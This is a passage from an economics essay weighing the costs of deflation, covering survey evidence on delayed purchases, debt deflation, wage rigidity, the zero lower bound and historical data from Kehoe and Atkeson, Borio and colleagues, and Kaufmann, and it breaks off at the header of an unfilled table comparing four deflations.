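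These studies cover countries where prices were mostly rising. *Price Expectations and Consumption under Deflation* (Hori and Shimizutani, 2005) uses data from Japan during deflation, taken from a government survey of about 2,400 paid volunteers each quarter between 2001 and 2004. People who expected prices to fall reported lower consumption and planned to buy fewer durables. Hori and Shimizutani conclude that these people were delaying purchases.

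This result would follow if people were postponing purchases, but there are reasons to doubt that explanation. In 2001 and 2002, people on average expected prices to fall by at most 0.2%, which would save $2 on a $1,000 washing machine. The question was also about everyday goods, and someone who expects cheaper groceries may not expect cheaper washing machines. Respondents also expected their incomes to fall by 1.5 to 3%. Hori and Shimizutani adjusted for expected income and fear of unemployment, but people who expect falling prices may be pessimistic in ways that the adjustment misses. Expected deflation reduced spending plans more among households with debts, which suggests that some were worried about repayments rather than waiting for lower prices.

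### Why the studies disagree

American surveys often contradict the idea that buyers postpone purchases when they expect lower prices. Bachmann, Berg and Sims used about 500 interviews a month from 1984 to 2012 and found that expected inflation had almost no effect on people's readiness to buy durable goods in normal times. When interest rates were near zero, each extra percentage point of expected inflation made people about 0.5 percentage points less likely to have a positive attitude towards buying durables, although theory predicts the opposite. People did respond to expected changes in nominal interest rates, so Bachmann and colleagues suspect that most households don't distinguish nominal rates from real ones. Only a small group who were good at forecasting inflation were readier to buy when they expected more of it.

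A newer study, *What Households Think Monetary Policy Does* (Grigoli, Sandri and colleagues, 2026), also found that Americans don't rush to buy when they expect inflation. The researchers surveyed more than 25,000 US households and gave randomly chosen groups different facts about prices, wages and interest rates to change their expectations. People who came to expect higher inflation planned to spend less. The researchers think the most likely reason is that people wanted a buffer against a higher cost of living. If this also works in reverse, people who expect lower inflation would spend more, but the experiment doesn't show how they would react to falling prices.

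Expected income explains part of the disagreement. Many people associate inflation with bad times, so those who expect higher inflation may buy less because they also expect to be poorer. Andrade and colleagues found that higher expected inflation was associated with more purchases only after they adjusted for expected income. Without the adjustment, the relation could be negative.

Whether buyers postpone purchases may depend on why prices are falling. When rising productivity lowers prices, people's money incomes hold up, so they can afford more and may buy sooner. When weak demand lowers prices, people worry about their jobs and may put off buying. A car dealer might therefore do well in the first case and badly in the second, even if buyers in both could save the same 2% by waiting.

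Households also differ in how easily they can change when they buy. D'Acunto and colleagues found an effect about 40% larger among households that were saving than among those drawing down savings or borrowing. *Macroeconomic stabilisation when nominal interest rates are constrained* (Kenny, Duca-Radu and Reuter) reports larger effects in euro-area countries where more people can save. *Homeownership and Attention to Inflation* (Piccolo and Gorodnichenko, 2025) reports US experiments from 2021 to 2023 in which homeowners changed their spending on durables after learning about inflation, but renters didn't. Because a lack of savings makes it hard to buy early but not to wait, studies of how people respond to higher inflation may understate how readily poorer households would postpone purchases, unless those households mostly buy when something breaks.

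Survey wording can reverse the result. Assenza, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *When Wording Changes What We Find*, asked about 3,900 Germans several versions of the question. Those who expected higher inflation were less likely to call it a good time to buy, and planned to spend less. But among people who had made a major purchase in the past three months, those who expected higher inflation had spent slightly more. Reports of past spending are probably the better guide to behaviour, because average reported spending in the past month had a correlation of 0.84 with German consumption over time, compared with 0.29 for spending plans.

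Wording can't be the whole explanation, since the earlier German study and the euro-area study also asked whether it was a good time to buy and found the opposite sign. Most purchases seem to depend on things other than expected prices. When Assenza and colleagues asked people when and why they buy durables, 93% agreed that they do so to replace something broken, 72% because they want innovative products and 51% because of special offers. Only 37.5% mentioned expected price rises in the near future.

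Ueda (2024), in *Inflation Expectations and Spending*, avoided the problem of wording by using bank records. He surveyed 2,626 customers of a large Japanese bank in February 2024 and told each of them one of three facts, chosen at random: that the public expected 10% inflation, that the central bank's target was 2%, or that past inflation had averaged 0.5%. Customers who heard about the target lowered their expected inflation by 1.7 percentage points more than those who heard the 10% figure, and customers who heard about past inflation lowered theirs by 1 point more. Ueda found no clear difference between the groups in how much money left their accounts over the following months.

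He calculates that, among customers with fairly steady spending, the experiment could have detected a change of about 1%. That is reasonably precise, but the euro-area estimate implies a change of less than 0.3% when expected inflation moves by 2 percentage points. Both results could be right, because people may respond to expected inflation, but too little for the effect to show up in a few thousand bank accounts.

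### Computers and AI chips

Computers are the usual counterexample to the postponement argument, because people buy them even though they know that better or cheaper ones are coming. A $1,000 laptop with the same percentages as the machine above has a user cost of $340 in the first year, or about $28 a month. A student without a computer would probably pay that to have one now. Someone with a working two-year-old laptop gains less from a new one and may wait another year.

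Of the $340, $200 comes from the falling relative price. General deflation of 2% would add another $20 if interest rates didn't adjust, and nothing if they did. Buyers who accept the $200 probably wouldn't be deterred by another $20. Rapid improvement also gives people a reason to replace what they have, which would fit with 72% of Germans saying they buy durables because they want innovative products.

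Sales can stay high even though many buyers wait, because each year some of those who waited buy. In the $100,000 machine example, firms that expect it to earn more than $34,000 a year buy now. Those that expect between $27,200 and $34,000 buy next year, and those that expect between $21,760 and $27,200 buy the year after. If many firms value their use of the machine at a little less than today's user cost, sales grow as the price falls.

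AI chips are a more extreme case. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and the price of the same computing power falls 40% a year. With a real interest rate of 4% and wear of 10%, the user cost for the first year is 54% of the price, or $16,200. Technology companies have nevertheless spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and the data centres that house them. They may expect a chip to earn more than its user cost in the first year, or fear that rivals will take their customers while they wait. Some of them may be wrong about the earnings. These purchases are consistent with the formula and disprove only the extreme claim that people won't buy anything that is getting cheaper.

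Computer sales are weaker evidence about total spending, because someone who puts off buying a laptop can spend the $1,000 on a holiday, which isn't getting cheaper. If people expect all prices to fall, they have the same reason to put off buying other durable goods, so total spending may drop.

The drop is mostly temporary, however. Suppose 120 households each replace their washing machine every ten years, so a shop sells one a month. If they all decide to keep each machine two months longer, the shop sells nothing for two months and then goes back to selling one a month. In the long run, its sales are only 1.6% lower. The danger is that the shop may lay off staff during those two months, and they may then put off purchases of their own. A cut in interest rates could persuade some households to buy sooner, but not if rates are already near zero.

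## Debts, wages and interest rates that cannot adjust

Deflation can do harm even if nobody hoards cash or postpones a purchase. People agree on loans and wages in dollars, and those amounts don't shrink when prices do. Interest rates can fall, but only until they get close to zero.

### How repaying debts can make them heavier

In 1933, Irving Fisher, in *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions*, argued that the worst slumps happen when people owe too much and prices then fall. His chain of events has nine links:

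1. Borrowers or lenders take fright, and borrowers sell goods and property in a hurry to repay their loans.
2. Repaying a bank loan cancels the deposit that the borrower pays with, so the quantity of money shrinks. People also spend money more slowly.
3. The price level falls.
4. The net worth of businesses falls faster than prices, and some go bankrupt.
5. Profits fall too.
6. Firms that are losing money cut output and lay people off.
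7. People become pessimistic.
8. They hoard money, which slows spending further.
9. Nominal interest rates fall, but real rates rise.

The fourth link follows from arithmetic. A firm with $1,000 of goods and equipment and $800 of debt has a net worth of $200. If all prices drop 10%, its assets are worth $900 and its net worth halves. If they drop 20%, its net worth falls to zero.

A borrower who sells property to repay a loan owes less, but when everybody sells at once, prices fall and each remaining dollar of debt becomes harder to earn. Fisher estimated that Americans reduced their debts by about 20% between 1929 and March 1933, while the purchasing power of a dollar rose about 75%. Measured in goods, the debts therefore grew by 40% (0.80 × 1.75 = 1.40). "The more the debtors pay, the more they owe," he wrote. If prices had fallen only 10%, the same repayments would have cut the real debt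 by 11%.

Deflation increases the real value of debts, so lenders gain what borrowers lose. Total spending can still fall because, as Krugman and Wells explain in their Macmillan textbook, borrowers are usually short of cash and have to cut back sharply, while lenders spend little of what they gain. If deflation shifts $100 from borrowers to lenders, and borrowers spend $90 less while lenders spend $30 more, total spending falls by $60.

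Fisher expected much less harm from a deflation that begins for reasons other than excessive debt, in a country without much debt. Deflation caused by better technology may still do serious harm, because he thought that excessive debt usually came from new chances to make large profits, often from inventions. Firms borrow most when they expect technology to be profitable, so a productivity boom could lower prices just when debts are unusually high.

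### When a borrower's income holds up

How much a borrower suffers depends on whether their income falls along with prices. The table compares two borrowers over ten years in which prices fall 2% a year. Each initially earns $50,000 a year and owes $15,000 of it in mortgage payments. One borrower's income stays the same in dollars, as in a productivity-driven deflation, and the other's falls 2% a year, as in a demand-driven one.

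| | At the start | After ten years, steady income | After ten years, falling income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $50,000 | $50,000 | $40,900 |
| Mortgage payments | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Payments as a share of income | 30% | 30% | 37% |
| What the rest buys, at the original prices | $35,000 | $42,800 | $31,600 |

Selgin answers Fisher's argument by saying that the first borrower has no reason to complain. The mortgage takes the same share of income as before, and the rest of the income buys 22% more. The second borrower's standard of living falls by almost 10%, even though an hour of work still buys as much as it did at the start.

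This reply is right about the average borrower if spending per worker does not fall. It is wrong about people who lose their jobs to the machines that lower prices, because their income can disappear while total income stays the same. It is also only partly right if the quantity of money is fixed. In the example year used earlier to compare the proposals, a fixed quantity of money lowers prices by 4% and hourly wages by 1%. Debts therefore take a growing share of pay, although the rest of a typical pay packet still buys more.

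A firm that falls behind its rivals is in trouble too, but deflation is a small part of the reason. Suppose a firm has $1,000,000 in sales and pays $900,000 in wages and $80,000 on its debts, leaving a profit of $20,000. Its rivals become 2% more productive and cut their prices 2%. If the firm matches their prices without improving its own methods, its sales fall to $980,000 and it makes no profit. With a stable price level, its sales would stay at $1,000,000, but wages would rise 2% and its profit would be only $2,000.

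Selgin's reply doesn't help people who borrowed expecting inflation, at least during the switch to falling prices. Some of them could refinance. When the economist Brad DeLong presented *Should We Fear Deflation?* in 1999, Benjamin Friedman pointed out that American homeowners with fixed-rate mortgages can usually replace them when interest rates fall. Suppose a homeowner pays 6% when people expect 2% inflation, and expectations then shift to 2% deflation. If the rate on new mortgages drops to 2%, refinancing restores the original real rate of 4%. But a homeowner who has lost a job, or whose house is worth less than the loan, may not find a lender, and governments usually can't replace their old bonds this way.

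John Cochrane (2014), in *Who is Afraid of a Little Deflation?*, grants that a sudden collapse in prices would bankrupt debtors, but he isn't worried about a slow decline. If a government owes 100% of a year's national income, an unexpected 2% deflation raises that to 102%, and he thinks it would take decades of this to cause a debt crisis. His figure assumes that output doesn't grow. If output also grew 2%, income in dollars would be flat and the ratio would barely change. Sumner, in *Wrong question, wrong answer* (2014), objects that Cochrane is discussing the wrong danger, because borrowers get into serious trouble when total income in dollars comes in 10 or 20% below what they expected when they borrowed, whatever happens to prices.

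### Why employers seldom cut pay

If wages fell as easily as prices, a drop in spending would do much less harm to employment. *Why Firms Lay Off Workers Instead of Cutting Wages* (Bertheau, Kudlyak and colleagues, 2025) is based on a summer 2021 survey of 3,013 Danish firms about how they had coped with the pandemic. Among firms that had lost revenue in 2020, 15% cut wages and 19% cut bonuses or other pay. Employers worried that cuts would damage morale and lead people to quit. A pay cut usually affects most of the staff, including the people a firm most wants to keep, whereas it can choose whom to lay off.

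Workers seem more willing to take a pay cut than their employers assume. *Pay cuts versus layoffs*, published by Microeconomic Insights, describes Steven Davis and Pawel Krolikowski's survey of people who had just begun to collect unemployment benefits in Illinois in late 2018. Of those who had lost their jobs permanently, 61% said they would have accepted a 5% pay cut to stay another year, and about a third said they would have accepted a 25% cut. Fewer than 3% had discussed any cut in pay, benefits or hours with their employer.

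Researchers disagree about how rare pay cuts are. Elsby and Solon (2019), in *How Prevalent Is Downward Rigidity in Nominal Wages?*, reviewed studies of payroll records and pay slips from 11 countries and found that when inflation is low, 15 to 25% of people who stay in the same job typically earn less than they did a year before. But Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz (2021), in *Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments*, found that only 2% of Americans who stay in a job have their base pay cut in a given year, while about 35% get no change. Much of the gap probably comes from overtime, bonuses and commission, which many payroll records include but base pay does not. So employers can reduce pay somewhat in a bad year, but most avoid cutting base pay.

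Pay cuts become more common in a severe slump. *Nominal Wage Adjustments during the Pandemic Recession* (Grigsby, Hurst and colleagues, 2021) counted as many US wage cuts in three months of 2020 as in the whole recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The 2020 cuts were concentrated among high earners and in firms that were also cutting many jobs, so they don't seem to have replaced layoffs.

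It is also unclear how many jobs lower wages would save. Most of the Danish employers said a pay cut would not have prevented their layoffs, and over half said at least 30% of the layoffs would have happened within two years anyway. Davis and Krolikowski estimate that a suitable pay cut could have prevented about a quarter of the permanent layoffs in their sample, but they relied on workers' guesses about what would have satisfied the employer. Seth Murray compared American firms that normally adjust wages at different times, and attributed 23% of the jump in job destruction in late 2008 to resistance to wage cuts. These findings do not support the idea that rigid wages explain most layoffs, though rigid wages could also discourage firms from hiring.

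### Average wages and wages in shrinking industries

Productivity-driven deflation doesn't require average wages to fall. Under Selgin's norm, they still rise about 1% a year in dollars. In the discussion of DeLong's paper, the economist Martin Baily said briefly that resistance to wage cuts need not be a problem when supply drives prices down.

But average wage growth doesn't show what happens in industries that are losing workers. Suppose five industries each employ a fifth of the workforce, and changes in demand mean that their wages should grow 4 percentage points slower than average, 2 points slower, at the average rate, 2 points faster and 4 points faster. The average rates in the table come from the earlier comparison of proposals.

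| | Average wage growth | Slowest industry | Fastest industry | Workers whose wage should fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% inflation | +5% | +1% | +9% | None |
| Zero inflation | +3% | −1% | +7% | 20% |
| Selgin's norm (prices fall 2%) | +1% | −3% | +5% | 40% |
| Fixed money (prices fall 4%) | −1% | −5% | +3% | 60% |

Workers in the slowest industry lose about 1% of their purchasing power in every row. With 2% inflation, their employer can bring this about with a small raise. Under Selgin's norm, it has to announce a 3% pay cut. If the employer doesn't dare, labour stays too expensive and the industry hires fewer people.

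Cochrane thinks this problem is small. A typical worker's pay rises about 2% a year with experience, and people change jobs about every four and a half years, which gives employers a chance to set a new wage. If everyone in the example got an extra 2% for experience, only 20% of workers, rather than 40%, would need a pay cut under Selgin's norm. Raises for experience help younger workers more than those at the top of their pay scale.

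Akerlof, Perry and Dickens (1996), in *Low Inflation or No Inflation*, made the best-known case for a little inflation for this reason. In 1962, when US inflation was about 1%, 47% of production workers in non-union manufacturing got no general raise, but fewer than one in a thousand worked for a firm that made a general wage cut. Wage changes therefore clustered at zero instead of spreading below it.

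The three economists then simulated an economy of thousands of firms whose fortunes changed at random and which rarely cut wages. Lowering inflation from 3% to zero raised unemployment by 1 to 3 percentage points. The rise was permanent because some firms are always doing badly. Looking back on this work, Akerlof and Dickens (2007) noted that a second paper, about people who think in dollars instead of purchasing power, had also found that very low inflation permanently raises unemployment.

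Payroll studies are the main reply to Akerlof and colleagues, who had dismissed earlier evidence of frequent pay cuts because people misremember their wages in surveys. In one survey, for example, 21% of the wage changes that researchers calculated for union members were cuts, but only 1.3% of those workers had a cut in their contracts. Payroll records don't depend on memory, and Elsby and Solon still found many people earning less than the year before. The later finding that base pay rarely falls supports Akerlof and colleagues, but firms can adjust pay through bonuses and overtime, so the estimate of 1 to 3 points is probably too high.

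Akerlof and colleagues doubted that workers would get used to pay cuts if inflation stayed at zero for long enough, because resistance to cuts seems to come from a sense of fairness, and in the United States it apparently grew stronger after the deflation of the early 1930s.

Their argument also depends on productivity growth. Employers can avoid cutting pay when money wages are growing, and money wages grow at roughly the rate of inflation plus labour productivity growth. Zero inflation with 1% productivity growth gives the same 1% wage growth as Selgin's norm does in the table. If their estimate is right, his proposal would cause about as much unemployment as they feared from zero inflation in a slow-growing economy. But if productivity grew 3% a year, zero inflation would leave about as much room for wage adjustment as 2% inflation does when productivity grows 1%. *Insights from the new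 AER* quotes Pierpaolo Benigno and Luca Antonio Ricci, who concluded that the best inflation rate may be positive, especially in countries with volatile economies or low productivity growth.

### A deflationary spiral in numbers

The neutral rate is the real interest rate at which the economy runs at capacity without pushing inflation up or down. It is usually positive, but it can drop below zero after a financial scare, when people want to save and few firms want to invest.

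Suppose the neutral rate is −1% and people expect prices to fall 2% a year. To get a real rate of −1%, the central bank needs a nominal rate of −3%. If its policy rate, the short-term interest rate it controls, is stuck at zero, the real rate is 2%, which is 3 percentage points too high.

We can see how this could get worse by assuming that each percentage point by which the real interest rate is too high keeps output 1% below capacity, and that each 1% shortfall adds a third of a percentage point to deflation the next year. We also assume that people expect prices to keep falling at the current rate.

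| Year | Change in prices | Policy rate | Real rate | Output relative to capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0% | 0% | 2.0% | −3.0% |
| 2 | −3.0% | 0% | 3.0% | −4.0% |
| 3 | −4.3% | 0% | 4.3% | −5.3% |
| 4 | −6.1% | 0% | 6.1% | −7.1% |

Normally the central bank would stop this by cutting its policy rate, but here it can't, and the real rate rises every year without anyone deciding to raise it. If people had expected 2% inflation when the neutral rate dropped, a policy rate of 1% would have been low enough to prevent the slump.

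Selgin's reply about the lower bound is that fast productivity growth tends to raise real interest rates. This is reasonable for normal years. In the earlier comparison, his norm left a real rate of 3% and a nominal rate of 1%. But if a scare lowers the neutral rate from 3% to −1%, the economy is in the first row of the table, even though productivity is growing as fast as before.

The numbers depend heavily on expected inflation. If people were confident that inflation would soon be 2%, a policy rate of zero would mean a real rate of −2%, and output would recover. Christopher Sims, commenting on DeLong's paper, warned that a central bank known for fighting inflation may find it hard to make a promise of future inflation convincing.

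Cochrane objects that a spiral like this has never happened in a modern economy with paper money. Japan had two decades of near-zero inflation without prices falling faster and faster. In a later paper, Cochrane added that inflation was stable, and if anything less volatile than before, while interest rates were stuck near zero. Sumner agrees that the risk is very small, but partly because even the Bank of Japan created enough money to avoid it. *Is John Cochrane Really an (Irving) Fisherian?* (2014) points out that nearly all the warnings from Paul Krugman that Cochrane had collected dated from 2009, soon after the financial crisis. The absence of a spiral doesn't prove such warnings wrong if policymakers acted to prevent one.

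Resistance to pay cuts may be another reason deflation doesn't keep accelerating. A firm that can't cut wages will eventually lose money on each sale if it keeps cutting prices. Akerlof and colleagues tested this by fitting their model to postwar data and using it to predict prices in the 1930s. A standard model predicted deflation throughout the decade because unemployment stayed high. Their model predicted that deflation would stop in the middle of the decade, as it did. DeLong calls resistance to pay cuts a form of insurance against debt deflation, with the drawback of higher unemployment when inflation is near zero. A long slump with mild deflation therefore looks more likely than the runaway deflation in the table.

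### Negative rates and bond buying

Central banks have been able to set interest rates slightly below zero. The European Central Bank lowered its deposit rate from −0.1% in 2014 to −0.5% in 2019, and the Swiss National Bank went to −0.75%. People tolerated this because cash is awkward to store in large amounts. In the example, a rate of −0.75% would lower the real rate from 2% to 1.25%, still above the −1% the economy needs.

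Robert Hall suggested in 1999 that the Federal Reserve could charge banks for their reserves during a deflation. Sims answered that if banks passed the charge on, people would withdraw their deposits and hold cash. Much lower rates would require a way to reduce the return on banknotes, as Gesell proposed.

A central bank can buy bonds to lower interest rates that are still above zero. A bond that pays $30 a year indefinitely yields 3% if it costs $1,000. If the central bank's purchases raise the price to $1,200, the yield drops to 2.5%, and companies that borrow for long periods should pay less interest too. Buying short-term government debt does almost nothing when its yield is already zero, because the central bank is swapping one safe asset that pays no interest for another. It could buy private loans instead, but Sims noted that taxpayers may then have to cover losses, which makes central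 bankers cautious.

Bernanke estimated in 2020 that bond buying and promises about future interest rates could together provide as much stimulus as cutting rates by about 3 percentage points. That would just close the gap in the first year of the example. But his estimate applies to economies where nominal rates are normally 2 or 3%. In a country with steady deflation, long-term yields would already be low, so the central bank would have less room to push them down.

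DeLong is less impressed by these tools. In Equitable Growth's *Fed Up Rethink 2% Inflation Target Blue-Ribbon Commission Conference Call*, he said that the 2% target had left monetary policy "greatly hobbled" for a decade. He asked why employment had been so low if the tools were sufficient.

### Whether deflation is worse than equal inflation

In his 1999 paper, DeLong argued that deflation does more damage than inflation of the same size, even when people anticipate both. Suppose the real interest rate should be 3%. If everyone expects 10% inflation, the nominal rate can rise to 13%, since it has no upper limit, and neither borrowers nor lenders lose. If everyone expects 10% deflation, the nominal rate would have to be −7%, but it can't fall far below zero, so borrowers pay a real rate of about 10%.

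High real rates discourage investment more when prices fall faster. The damage to borrowers' finances depends more on how far prices fall in total. DeLong adds that lenders normally treat a missed payment as a sign of bad management and push the firm to restructure or close. During a deflation, well-run firms miss payments too, so lenders may break them up.

He also thought that central banks could easily be taken by surprise. By his estimate, a rise in the Fed's interest rate has little effect on prices for a year and a half, and forecasts of the price level two and a half years ahead had a standard error of at least 3.8%. If the errors are normally distributed, prices would be more than 7.5% below the forecast about one time in 40. Sims replied that a more conventional forecasting model has a standard error of 2.8%, which would make such a miss six or seven times rarer.

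Sims agreed that deflation was a danger but thought inflation might be the greater one. People can adapt to either if it is steady, as long as prices don't fall faster than the real return on capital. A government can end a severe deflation by handing out money, which is popular, whereas ending a severe inflation usually takes painful tax rises or spending cuts. But he conceded that the real return can fall unexpectedly and make a previously harmless rate of deflation disruptive, which matters a great deal for anyone who wants permanent deflation.

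DeLong's floor is therefore a strong argument against fast deflation, and against mild deflation where the neutral rate is low or unstable. It gives little reason to avoid prices falling 1% a year where the neutral rate is 4%.

### Why central banks chose 2%

DeLong concluded that policy should keep inflation "consistently on the high side of zero", and most central banks do. In its short explanation of its 2% target, the Federal Reserve says that low and stable inflation helps households and businesses make sound decisions about saving, borrowing and investment. That argument supports stability, but it would apply equally to inflation held steady at zero. There are three other reasons for choosing 2% rather than zero.

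Positive inflation gives a central bank more room to cut interest rates. If the neutral rate is normally 1%, 2% inflation gives a normal policy rate of 3%, which the central bank can cut by 3 points in a recession before reaching zero. With zero inflation, it can cut by only 1 point. With 2% deflation, the policy rate should be −1% even in a normal year, so the central bank has no room to cut when a recession begins. The Federal Reserve's *Guide to changes in the 2020 Statement on Longer-Run Goals* reports that officials judged that the neutral level of interest rates had declined and that rates would hit the lower bound more often than in the past. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Monetary Policy Strategy, Tools, and Communications* adds that if inflation averages less than 2%, people may come to expect lower inflation, which pulls inflation down further.

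Cochrane compares this to wearing tight shoes all day for the relief of taking them off. Sumner compares it instead to owning one pair of shoes two sizes too large, for days so cold that you need four pairs of socks.

A smaller reason is that official figures tend to overstate inflation, so a central bank that aimed for a measured zero would in effect be choosing mild deflation. The remaining reason is that inflation lets struggling employers reduce real wages without cutting pay in dollars.

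These arguments don't establish 2% as the best inflation rate. Akerlof and colleagues wrote that they were confident the best rate wasn't zero, but couldn't say which low rate it was. The best rate also depends on the economy. If productivity grew 2 percentage points faster, wages could grow as quickly with stable prices as they do now with 2% inflation, so most of the wage argument for inflation would no longer apply. Central banks would still want some inflation to give them room to cut interest rates, unless the neutral rate also rose and stayed higher in recessions.

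## What two centuries of falling prices show

If falling prices do as much harm as the arguments about debts, wages and interest rates suggest, economies should have done worse when prices fell. Bordo and Filardo point out that prices in many countries fell about as often as they rose in the century before the First World War, so economists have plenty of cases to check.

### Deflation without depression

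Kehoe and Atkeson (2004), in *Deflation and Depression*, divided at least 100 years of price and output data for each of 17 countries into five-year episodes, such as 1924–29 and 1929–34. They counted an episode as a deflation if prices fell on average over the five years, and as a depression if output did. Their counts are reported in a Mises Daily article, also titled *Deflation and Depression*, from an institute that promotes Austrian economics. From 1929 to 1934, all 16 countries with data had deflation and 8 had a depression. In all other episodes, 65 of 73 deflations came without a depression, and 21 of 29 depressions came without deflation.

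Prices rose in most periods, with or without a depression, so it isn't very striking that most depressions came without deflation. Seventeen countries with a century of data have at least 340 five-year episodes. Outside 1929–34, at least 250 episodes had no deflation, and 21 of those were depressions, or at most about 8%. Of the 73 episodes with deflation, 8 were depressions, or 11%. Depressions were therefore somewhat more common when prices fell, but most deflations came without one.

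Kehoe and Atkeson also estimated that, across all episodes, growth was 0.08 percentage points lower on average when inflation was one point lower. Mises Daily calls this difference "piddling", but if deflation caused it, switching from 2% inflation to 2% deflation would lower growth by about 0.3 points a year and leave output about 9% lower after 30 years. A better reason to doubt the estimate is its heavy dependence on the Great Depression. Without 1929–34, it drops to 0.04, which could easily be chance.

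Five-year averages also hide short slumps. An economy that shrinks 5% a year for two years and then grows 5% a year for three ends up 4% larger. Kehoe and Atkeson would not count this as a depression, although many people would have lost their jobs.

A straight line can also miss a curved relation. Suppose growth is 1% when prices fall 3%, 3% when they rise 3%, and 1% again when they rise 20%. A straight line through these points is almost flat, even though growth is much higher with mild inflation than with deflation. *Moderate Inflation and the Deflation-Depression Link* (Benhabib, 2006), a working paper, allows for such a curve and reports that higher inflation went with higher growth in the range from deflation to moderate inflation.

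### Falling house prices

Borio, Erdem and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published *The costs of deflations* in 2015. The paper uses yearly data for up to 38 economies from 1870 to 2013 and counts as a deflation year any year in which consumer prices fell. The table gives average growth in output per head.

| | Deflation years in the data | Growth when prices rose | Growth when prices fell | Difference (points) |
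|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 (gold standard) | 294 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1 |
| 1920–28 | 100 | 3.5% | 2.3% | 1.2 |
| 1929–38 | 140 | 3.5% | −0.8% | 4.3 |
| 1947–2013 | 129 | 2.7% | 3.2% | −0.5 |
| All years | 663 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

Most of the overall gap comes from 1929–38. The average difference, weighted by the number of deflation years in each period, is about 1 point with that decade and less than 0.2 without it. The high growth in deflation years since 1947 is weak evidence about permanent deflation, because those deflations lasted only a year and a half on average.

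Borio and colleagues also looked at long deflations, in which prices stayed below their peak for at least five years. Under the gold standard, growth per head slowed from 1.7% a year in the five years before the peak to 1.1% in the five years after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Between the world wars, it fell from 3% to −0.6%. The data include only four such deflations since the Second World War, two in Japan and one each in China and Hong Kong. Growth was slightly faster after those peaks, but four cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

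Falling house prices were much more clearly linked to slow growth. Since the Second World War, growth per head has dropped from 3.1% a year before a long fall in house prices to 0.3% after it began. When Borio and colleagues considered consumer, house and share prices together, total growth over five years was about 10 percentage points lower after a peak in either house or share prices. In that analysis, a peak in consumer prices was no longer linked to a clear slowdown, even between the wars.

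One explanation is the size of the losses. In the 2008 crisis, American houses lost about $9.1 trillion in value. If consumer prices had fallen 1% a year for three years, the real value of all American debts would have risen by only about $1.1 trillion, and lenders would have gained what borrowers lost. But a switch from 2% inflation to 2% deflation, a change of 4 points a year, could shift nearly $9 trillion from borrowers to lenders in six years, though the sum would be smaller if many borrowers refinanced.

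Borio and colleagues found no sign that high debt made deflation in consumer prices more damaging, contrary to Irving Fisher's theory of debt deflation. Falling house prices seemed to do more damage after a credit boom. They call this analysis exploratory. For the early decades they had figures only for bank loans, and for the years between the wars they had five usable peaks in consumer prices.

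Controlling for house prices may also hide some of the harm that deflation does. If lenders sell the homes of borrowers bankrupted by falling prices, house prices drop because of the deflation. The calculation would still attribute the economic slump to house prices.

### Errors in old price data

Economists have poor data on nineteenth-century prices, which makes it hard to compare years of rising prices with years of falling prices. Kaufmann (2020), in *Is Deflation Costly After All?*, describes how economists built the standard American consumer price index. For part of the century they used prices recorded by farmers in Vermont. For several items in the 1880s, including rent, they had figures only for the start and end of the decade and drew a straight line between them. Kaufmann built a second index from wholesale prices. In 29% of years, one index shows prices rising while the other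 shows them falling.

These mistakes don't cancel out, even if they are random. They make deflation look more harmless than it was:

1. Suppose that prices truly rise in 50 years of a century and fall in the other 50. Industrial output grows 8% a year when prices rise and 3% when they fall, so the true shortfall is 5 percentage points.
2. Because of errors in the price index, economists put a fifth of the years in each group into the other group.
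3. The 50 years they count as deflation now consist of 40 real deflation years and 10 inflation years. Average growth in this group is 4%.
4. The 50 years they count as inflation consist of 40 real inflation years and 10 deflation years, with average growth of 7%.
5. The shortfall looks like 3 points instead of 5.

Errors in the price index can also distort estimates of real output, because statisticians use the index to calculate them. If spending grows 3% and prices are flat, but the index wrongly shows a 2% fall, they will report real growth of about 5% instead of 3%, and deflation will seem to have coincided with a boom. Kaufmann avoided this problem by using a measure of American industrial production based on physical quantities.

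To correct the misclassification, he used both price indexes. If each were wrong a fifth of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 4% of years. In the example, growth would average 3.3% in years when both indexes show falling prices and 7.7% when both show rising prices. The shortfall would be 4.4 points, much closer to the true 5. Statistical methods can then estimate the part still missing. The table shows his results for the United States from 1800 to 1899.

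| | Industrial growth when prices rose | Industrial growth when prices fell | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard index only | 6.5% | 4.5% | 2.1 |
| Two indexes with unrelated errors | 7.8% | 3.3% | 4.5 |
| Two indexes that are often wrong together | 9.7% | 2.1% | 7.6 |

Kaufmann thinks the two indexes are probably wrong at the same time fairly often, because they share some gaps. But to get 7.6 points, he had to assume how often this happens. He chose 15%, based on an experiment in which he recalculated modern American inflation with nineteenth-century methods. The margins of error are also wide, at roughly 1 to 8 points for the middle estimate and 3 to 12 for the last one.

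British figures, which are probably more reliable, show the same pattern. From 1830 to 1899, unemployment was 2 percentage points higher in deflation years when deflation is measured by the consumer price index alone, and 4 points higher after the same correction.

Kaufmann's work seriously weakens the argument that the nineteenth century proves falling prices are harmless. But American industry still grew in deflation years by all his estimates, so his work doesn't show that falling prices stopped growth. His measure also leaves out farming, then a large part of the economy. A good harvest lowers food prices and raises total output, but much of that gain would not appear in industrial production.

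### Cause, policy and changed conditions

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of deflation on growth, because other things affect both prices and growth. Suppose deflation reduces growth by 1 percentage point, but the inventions that lower prices raise growth by 1 point. Growth is then the same whether prices rise or fall, even though the deflation does harm. Deflation could also look harmful when it has no effect, because people spend less in a recession, which lowers both output and prices. This could explain part of the shortfall Kaufmann found. Kehoe and Atkeson acknowledged that they hadn't controlled for anything.

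The data also include no central bank that promised decades of falling prices and kept the promise, and none has tried Selgin's productivity norm. Under the gold standard, nobody chose the rate at which prices changed, and people had little reason to expect a fall to continue forever. Britain deliberately lowered prices after the First World War to restore the pound's old value in gold, but that required only a single fall in the price level.

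Mild deflation could be more harmful today than in 1880, though a catastrophic one is less likely. When Borio and colleagues wrote in 2015, debts were at or near record levels relative to income. Before 1914, governments seldom expected monetary policy to end a recession, so room to cut interest rates mattered less than it does now. But governments now insure bank deposits and can create money without acquiring more gold, which makes a collapse like that of the early 1930s easier to prevent.

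### Four deflations compared

Individual episodes give a better idea of cause than averages do.

| | Prices | Main cause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
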